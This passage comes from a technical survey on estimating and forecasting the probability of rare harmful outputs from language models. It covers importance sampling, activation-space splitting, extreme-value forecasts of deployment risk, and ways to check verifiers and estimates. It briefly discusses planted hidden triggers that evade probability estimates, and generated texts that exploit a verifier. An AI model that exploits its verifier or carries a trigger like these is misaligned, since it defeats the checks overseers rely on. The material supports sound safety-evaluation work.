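The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, averaged over the eight distributions. These factors are calculated from the squared errors of the logarithms that Wu and Hilton report after applying a correction fitted to the true values.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
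| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Independent tokens with gradients | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Markov chain over inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The input searches were the most accurate methods at every model size. The version with independent tokens was best on the one-layer model and the Markov chain was best on the four-layer model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The best method was typically off by a factor of four to six, while always guessing a single well-chosen constant was off by a factor of about 13. Results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the Markov chain was by far the best method for a prompt that spells out an acronym, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat it on Spanish tokens.

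### When nobody can find an example

Despite these results, Wu and Hilton argue for more work on extrapolating from activations. Importance sampling over inputs has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that uses the hash function SHA-256 to scramble its input into a 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces a given string is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives each string a probability of 2^-256 without any search.

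The example assumes that the target has no special connection to D. If someone chooses the target by hashing an input that D produces once in a million draws, the target's probability is at least 10^-6, and the random model underestimates it by about 71 orders of magnitude. A hidden trigger in a language model could cause the same kind of error. Extrapolation can replace the search only if its assumptions hold for the failure in question, and they probably don't hold for one that someone planted.

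Developers could also use these estimates to prevent failures, by training a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimate from activations could lower the probability of failures even when nobody has found an input that causes them.

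### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), uses splitting instead of recombining activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. The program starts with 2,000 whitened activation vectors from random inputs, then works in rounds, as when splitting texts. About 40% of the vectors survive each round. The program copies the survivors and uses a Markov chain to move each copy 900 times. Reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds.

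The first vectors come from real inputs, but the chain needs a formula for how probable any other vector is. Parulekar and Liu assume that each whitened number independently follows Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails. This fitted distribution is the prior, and the method estimates the event's probability under it instead of under D. The choice of distribution matters a great deal far from the centre. A normally distributed number exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while one with this t-distribution does so about once in 1,100.

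A test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model shows the effect. Lower degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.

| Prior for each number | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| t-distribution, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| t-distribution, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| t-distribution, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal distribution | 92% |

The prior hardly mattered with two other input distributions. Parulekar and Liu chose their prior by testing on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which plain sampling can measure. This is sensible, but it assumes that a prior that works for those events also works for events a million times rarer. The chain may also reach activation vectors that no input can produce.

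On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, without a correction fitted to the true values, the input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never did, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. GA-AMLS estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and which of these two methods ranks higher depends on the loss function. The reference values are also uncertain, since a token of probability 10^-9 should appear only about four times in 2^32 inputs. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition under a roughly symmetric loss.

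Repeating GA-AMLS on the same token gave nearly the same answer each time. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the errors on a logarithmic scale. Almost all the error comes from how well the prior suits the token, so agreement between runs does not show that an estimate is accurate. The method also takes 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition and three to seven times as long as the input searches. The searches might have returned fewer zeros if they had run for as long as GA-AMLS.

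### Choosing the distribution of prompts

All these results concern single tokens and inputs that hardly resemble real prompts. Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to whole replies. Their method needs only the replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their program draws a short list of normally distributed numbers and uses a fixed rule to convert it into one point per position of the prompt. It then replaces each point with the nearest token embedding of a second, openly available model. The rule doesn't ensure that the tokens form a sentence, but it lets the program move gradually towards prompts with longer or more repetitive replies by nudging the underlying numbers.

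The estimated probabilities changed substantially with the choice of the second model, because each choice defines a different distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates in deployment. Predicting what users will encounter requires queries like the ones users send.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

A developer can collect a few thousand realistic queries, but a deployed model may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest risks in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest risk among the many queries received in deployment. They define a query's risk as the probability that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the bad behaviour. This probability shows how close a query comes to causing a failure, whereas a single reply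 shows only whether a failure occurred.

Let Q(n) be the level of risk that one query in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large n

−log( −log Q(n) ) = c × log n + d

so the points lie on a straight line when plotted on these scales. The program fits the constants c and d to the ten riskiest test queries and extends the line. Suppose the fitted line halves the exponent of the risk with every tenfold increase in queries. If the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a risk of 10^-8, the forecast is 10^-4 for 10,000 queries, 10^-2 for 100,000 and 10^-1 for a million. With only ten points, the slope is uncertain. If the exponent shrinks by 40% each time instead of 50%, the forecast for 100,000 queries falls from 0.01 to about 0.001.

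The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. One of these, the Gumbel family, gives a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues have no proof that the risks of queries belong to this family. They support the choice by testing the forecasts and by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

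The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each one. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

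A low highest risk doesn't make a deployment safe. The chance that at least one of n replies is harmful is

1 − (1 − risk of query 1) × … × (1 − risk of query n)

If 100,000 independent queries each have a 10^-5 risk of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined probability, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test queries.

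### The proxy for a query's risk

These tests needed the risks of millions of queries, and measuring each by repeated sampling would have taken far too much computation. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence that contains the dangerous answer, which takes a single pass through the network. This underestimates the risk because it leaves out responses that give the same information in other words. The size of the error probably differs from query to query, so a single correction factor wouldn't fix it, and the queries with the highest estimates may not be the riskiest.

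In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword from the answer. The highest risks again often lay roughly on a line, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But these risks were much larger, since 100 replies to a query with a risk of 10^-6 will almost certainly include none with the keyword. The test is good evidence that the method can forecast the risk from queries that produce such replies fairly often, but it provides little evidence about much smaller risks.

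Angell and colleagues criticise the fixed sentence and use their importance sampling estimates instead. With 309 requests and 25 rewordings of each, they had 7,725 queries, which they split at random into a test set of 30% and a simulated deployment of 70%. For independent queries from the same distribution,

P(at least one of n queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − P(risk of one query is at most τ)^n

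For example, if 2% of the test queries have a risk above 0.1, the chance that 100 queries include at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The predictions closely matched the results of the simulated deployment at several values of τ.

This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because it doesn't extend the tail beyond the test queries. If no test query has a risk above τ, the formula gives zero for every n. Because the queries were split at random, almost every deployment query also had a rewording in the test set. The chance that all of a request's rewordings landed in the deployment set was only 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. The result therefore shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests. Testing them on new requests would require keeping all the rewordings of a request on the same side of the split.

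### When deployment contains something new

Both forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it. Even a test set drawn from real usage can miss rare, high-risk queries. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to an unusual kind with a risk of 0.5, and all the others have tiny risks. A test of 1,000 queries misses this kind 99% of the time, and the fitted line then describes only the others. A deployment of a million queries will contain about ten queries of the unusual kind.

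Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts of this type failed on real prompts. They used prompts labeled toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the prompts were split at random and the second set was only about eight times as large.

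Underprediction is the more dangerous error. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, on its own, fitting a line to the ten highest scores usually makes forecasts slightly too high, which matches the results on dangerous substances. Forecasts that are too low across all eleven models therefore suggest that the tail bends away from the line or that the small sets lacked the riskiest kinds of prompt.

If common queries carry no information about the rare kind, a better formula can't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, blocking any change that would raise an input's risk. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new inputs about 60-fold and lowered the worst risks about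 as much as training directly against them. A version that changes the model as little as possible typically cut the squared error about threefold on the toxic prompts. The large set must still contain the rare kinds of input, because failures that never appear in it can't affect the training.

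## Checking a sampler or an estimate before relying on it

Schwarzer and Niekum could tell the forecasts were too low because they had measured the risks being forecast. Real rare events usually have no such measurement, so errors in the sampler, the verifier and the estimate have to be found in other ways.

### Passing the verifier and matching the distribution

The share s of a sampler's texts that pass the verifier is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether those texts appear in the right proportions. The forward KL from the conditioned distribution to the sampler q reflects both the pass rate and the proportions, and subtracting −log s from it leaves the distortion among the texts that pass. For example, a sampler with a 98% pass rate and a forward KL of 1.5 has a distortion of 1.48, while one with a 50% pass rate and a forward KL of 0.8 has a distortion of 0.11.

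To calculate the forward KL, one averages log(p(y)/q(y)) over texts from the conditioned distribution and subtracts log P(A). This requires some exact conditioned texts and a reliable value of P(A). In their work on twist functions, Zhao and colleagues trap the normalising constant Z, which is P(A) for a yes-or-no attribute, between two bounds:

- For the lower bound, the program draws K texts from the sampler, averages their importance weights and takes the logarithm. It repeats this and averages the logarithms. An average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the expected result is at most log Z.
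- For the upper bound, it does the same but replaces one of the K texts with an exact sample from the target. Exact samples tend to have larger weights than the proposal's own draws, and the expected result is at least log Z.

If the program resamples, it must keep a copy of the exact text in every round. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. With a yes-or-no attribute, K must be large enough that almost every batch contains a success, because a batch without one gives an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

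The bounds can expose under-coverage, as with the earlier proposal that almost never produces a refusal followed by compliance. With K = 1,000, its lower bound corresponds to a probability of about 8 × 10^-5. One exact sample in five refuses and then complies, and its weight of 20 raises its batch's average weight to about 0.02. Averaging the logarithms of the batch averages gives an upper bound of about 2.4 × 10^-4. The true value, 10^-4, lies between the bounds, and the threefold gap is a clear sign of under-coverage.

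The gap between the two logarithms also limits how far the sampler's output distribution can be from the target. If the program returns one of its K texts, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, the forward and reverse KL divergences between that text's distribution and the target add up to at most this gap, which is 1.1 in the example.

One exact sample is enough to calculate an upper bound, but not for a dependable test. In the example, a single exact sample misses the neglected route 80% of the time, and ten samples all miss it 11% of the time. Rejection sampling takes about a million draws to produce ten exact samples of an event with probability 10^-5, and ten billion if the probability is 10^-9.

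Without exact samples, an importance sampling estimate gives only a probabilistic lower bound on P(A). The estimate is unbiased and never negative, so it can exceed 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs. An estimate of 10^-6 is therefore good evidence that P(A) is at least 5 × 10^-8, even if the proposal is poor. P(A) could still be much higher than the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues used their bounds to compare samplers on the divergence in both directions, where lower values are better. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

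| Method | Toxic stories, reverse KL | Toxic stories, forward KL | Filling a gap, reverse KL | Filling a gap, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| Distributional policy gradients | 1.09 | 1.12 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 | 23.93 | 8.87 |

On toxic stories, PPO is the best of the three by reverse KL but the worst by forward KL. Someone who measured only the reverse KL, which can be estimated without exact samples from the target, would choose the sampler that misses more of the target than the other two.

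### What perplexity and diversity miss

Many papers report perplexity and diversity instead, because neither requires samples from the target. Both can look right even when the sampler produces texts in the wrong proportions. In the earlier grammar for five binary digits, masking produces 00000 half the time instead of once in 17. The masked texts still have exactly the same perplexity as correctly conditioned ones, because the base model gives every accepted string the same probability.

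Diversity does fall in this example, from 4.1 bits of entropy to 3, but only someone who knew the correct value would recognise this as a fault. An error can also leave diversity unchanged. A sampler that writes 40% angry and 60% sarcastic reviews has the same diversity across the two kinds as one with those proportions reversed. Correct conditioning may itself raise perplexity and reduce diversity, so neither measure has a general target value.

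### When most flagged texts are false alarms

Even a perfectly faithful sampler reproduces the verifier's mistakes. The rate at which a verifier flags texts is

measured rate = true rate × share of real cases it catches + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and the verifier flags every harmful reply but also one in 1,000 harmless replies, the measured rate is about 100 times too high, and only about 1% of flagged replies are harmful.

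Subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate gives the true rate to within 10% only if the false-positive rate is known to within 10^-6, which takes about a billion harmless replies with reliable labels. Reading flagged replies is much less work. About 100 out of 10,000 flagged replies will be harmful, which is enough to estimate the share of real cases to within 10%. Multiplying the measured rate by this share corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies that the verifier misses. If the verifier catches only half of the harmful replies, the corrected rate is still half the true rate.

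With importance sampling, the reader should choose which hits to check in proportion to their weights. Suppose a proposal produces 90 harmful replies with a weight of 10^-5 each and 10 false alarms with a weight of 0.01 each. Then 90% of the hits are real, but they contribute less than 1% of the estimate.

### Texts unlike the verifier's training data

A verifier's false-positive rate depends on the texts it grades, so its published rate may not apply to a particular model and prompt. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, trained BERT to recognise toxic comments on news sites, then tested it against human labels on text written by GPT-3.

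When the prompts were ordinary sentences from the web, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.54. This score combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and 1 is perfect. When the prompts asked for a creative but hateful or controversial statement by someone in a given profession, the score fell to 0.16. Agreement between people and Perspective, the toxicity service used in the tests of TRACE, also fell between the two sets, from 0.36 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both measures depend on how common toxic texts are, so the classifiers may account for only part of the difference.

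One cause is that a classifier can rely on clues that happen to accompany the attribute in its training data. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training set and to the non-toxic comments in the test set. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, which made grammar a better clue than content. The classifier was then right only 6% of the time, and the best method meant to make it ignore such clues reached 16%. On the real GPT-3 texts, these methods did not help significantly unless the researchers could tune them on samples of the text to be graded.

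BERT and GPT-3 are old, so these scores are weak evidence of how often current judge models fail. A current judge still needs testing on labelled texts from the base model whose outputs it will grade, with the prompts that will be used.

### Texts that exploit the verifier

Under exact conditioning, false alarms appear only in proportion to how often the base model writes them. Training or gradient steps that raise the verifier's score can make a false alarm common even if the base model almost never writes it.

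Yang and colleagues warn that a proposal may reach the event through texts that are very unnatural for the base model. Such texts use up draws but add almost nothing to the estimate, because their importance weights are tiny. The proposal may also undersample the ways the base model would actually reach the event. If 99% of 1,000 hits are nonsense, the estimate depends almost entirely on the other ten, and it will usually be too low if those ten leave out a natural way of reaching the event.

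A second verifier that wasn't used for steering can reveal some of these texts, as in Du and colleagues' tests of their Markov chains. But it will miss any mistakes that both verifiers make, and shared mistakes are likely if they were trained on similar data.

### Healthy diagnostics, wrong estimates

The effective sample size stays high when the draws miss a route, because the missing texts contribute no weights. Yang and colleagues show that, with unlimited draws, the effective sample size would be a share 1/(1 + D) of the hits, where D is the chi-square divergence within the event. For the proposal that rarely produces replies which refuse and then comply, D is about 20,000, so the correct share is about 0.005%. But in 99.9% of batches of 1,000 draws, the calculated share is 100%.

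Diagnostics for Markov chains have the same weakness. Parulekar and Liu checked the chains in GA-AMLS, their splitting method for activations. The chains accepted about 57% of proposed moves, as intended, and the scores became nearly independent of earlier ones after about 9 to 13 of the 900 steps in each round. The acceptance rates looked just as good in runs whose estimates were more than 1,000 times too low. The chains sampled the assumed distribution of activations properly, but that distribution was wrong in the tail.

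Repeated runs agreed closely, so they didn't reveal the error either. Changing the assumption was more informative. For hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu tried a distribution in which several activations tend to be extreme together. The number of estimates at least 1,000 times too low fell, but only from one of the 12 tokens to none.

For importance sampling, the equivalent is a second proposal made in a different way. Its hits can also be used to test the first proposal, because the first proposal's weight can be calculated for any text, including one it would never produce. In the two-route example, a single reply that refuses and then complies would reveal the missing route, because its weight would be 20, compared with 0.00016 for the replies the first proposal had found. Two proposals trained on the same surrogate may well miss the same route, so agreement between them is weaker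 evidence.

### Putting a limit beside a zero

An estimate of zero only means that no draw was in A. For n independent draws from the base model, the 95% upper limit on the probability of A is then about 3/n. If the verifier catches only half of the real cases, the limit on the real rate is about 6/n.

If the draws come from a proposal, the limit of 3/n applies to how often the proposal produces the event, and the base model may produce it more often. If no weight can exceed M, then P(A) is at most M times the proposal's probability of A, so the limit on P(A) is 3M/n. A proposal that draws half of its complete texts from the base model has M = 2, and 10,000 draws without a hit give a limit of 0.0006. Mixing the two models equally at each of the first ten tokens, with the base model writing the rest, only guarantees M = 1,024, which raises the limit to about 0.3, too high to be useful. If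 the weights have no known maximum, seeing no hits sets no upper limit on P(A). Neither formula applies to the steps of a Markov chain, because they aren't independent.

### Scoring estimates against known answers

Where the true probability is known, a scoring rule turns the errors into numbers. With the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, a zero costs infinity. The finite alternative from Parulekar and Liu, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, adds up the distance from the truth over every value t between the truth and the estimate, weighted by

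1 / (t + ε)^α

The small number ε prevents division by zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is too low by a given factor gets about the same penalty as one that is too high by that factor. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. A further weight makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same at every level of rarity.

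Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error instead. They repeat the estimate many times, take the absolute value of log10(estimate/truth) each time, and report the 95th percentile of these errors. The last column below shows this error for a single estimate. The penalties for an estimate of zero are for a true probability of 10^-8, with the values of ε in Parulekar and Liu's main comparison.

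| Estimate | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-Power, α = 1.5 | Shifted-Power, α = 2 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Zero | infinite | about 100 | about 30,000 | infinite |

Whether Quadratic Logit Decomposition or GA-AMLS looks better depends on the choice of α. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, while some GA-AMLS estimates are far too low. The table gives their average losses on Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

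| Model | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has the lower loss of the two methods at α = 1.5, though only slightly on the two-layer model, and a much higher loss at α = 2. A few severe underestimates cause most of this reversal. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal inputs alone account for 93% of GA-AMLS's average loss at α = 2. The ranking of the two methods hardly depended on ε, but the losses of the input searches, which often return zero, fell steeply as ε grew. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for a neutral comparison and 3 to 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks. At α = 3, the loss for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times the loss for a tenfold overestimate.

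The rules also favor different estimates when the true probability is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10^-6 or 10^-8. The average Itakura–Saito loss is lowest at the mean, about 5 × 10^-7. At a billion queries a day, this gives about 500 events a day, which is the correct average. The average squared log error is lowest at 10^-7, which gives 100. Parulekar and Liu argue that their extra weight for rarity creates no incentive to misreport a probability. This is true when the estimator knows the probability, but in this example, where it doesn't, the average weighted loss at α = 1.5 is also lowest at 10^-7 rather than at the mean.

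A score based on a limited number of runs can't show errors that didn't occur in them. For batches of 1,000 draws from the proposal that neglects a route, the true average squared relative error is about 40. But 100 such batches usually include none of the rare, huge overestimates, and the measured average is then about 0.04. The quantile log error is more stable because it ignores the worst 5% of runs. Its value for this proposal is about 0.1, which reflects the typical error well but not the rare overestimates.

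### A checklist

1. **Known-answer tests.** Choose the scoring rule first. Then run the complete method on events whose probabilities are known, such as the appearance of single tokens, and on a more common version of the real event that plain sampling can count.
2. **Repeated runs.** Repeat everything with new random numbers, including the training of the proposal. Report all the estimates, and give an upper limit with each zero or state that there is none. Large differences show that the estimate is unreliable, but close agreement doesn't show that it is right.
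3. **A second proposal.** Build it from a different surrogate or a different kind of change to the model. Calculate each proposal's weights for the other's hits, and look for weights far above the rest.
4. **Hand-read hits.** Read flagged texts in proportion to their weights and correct the estimate for the false alarms. Also read some texts that the verifier passed as harmless, preferably from the proposals, where any real cases it missed should be more common.
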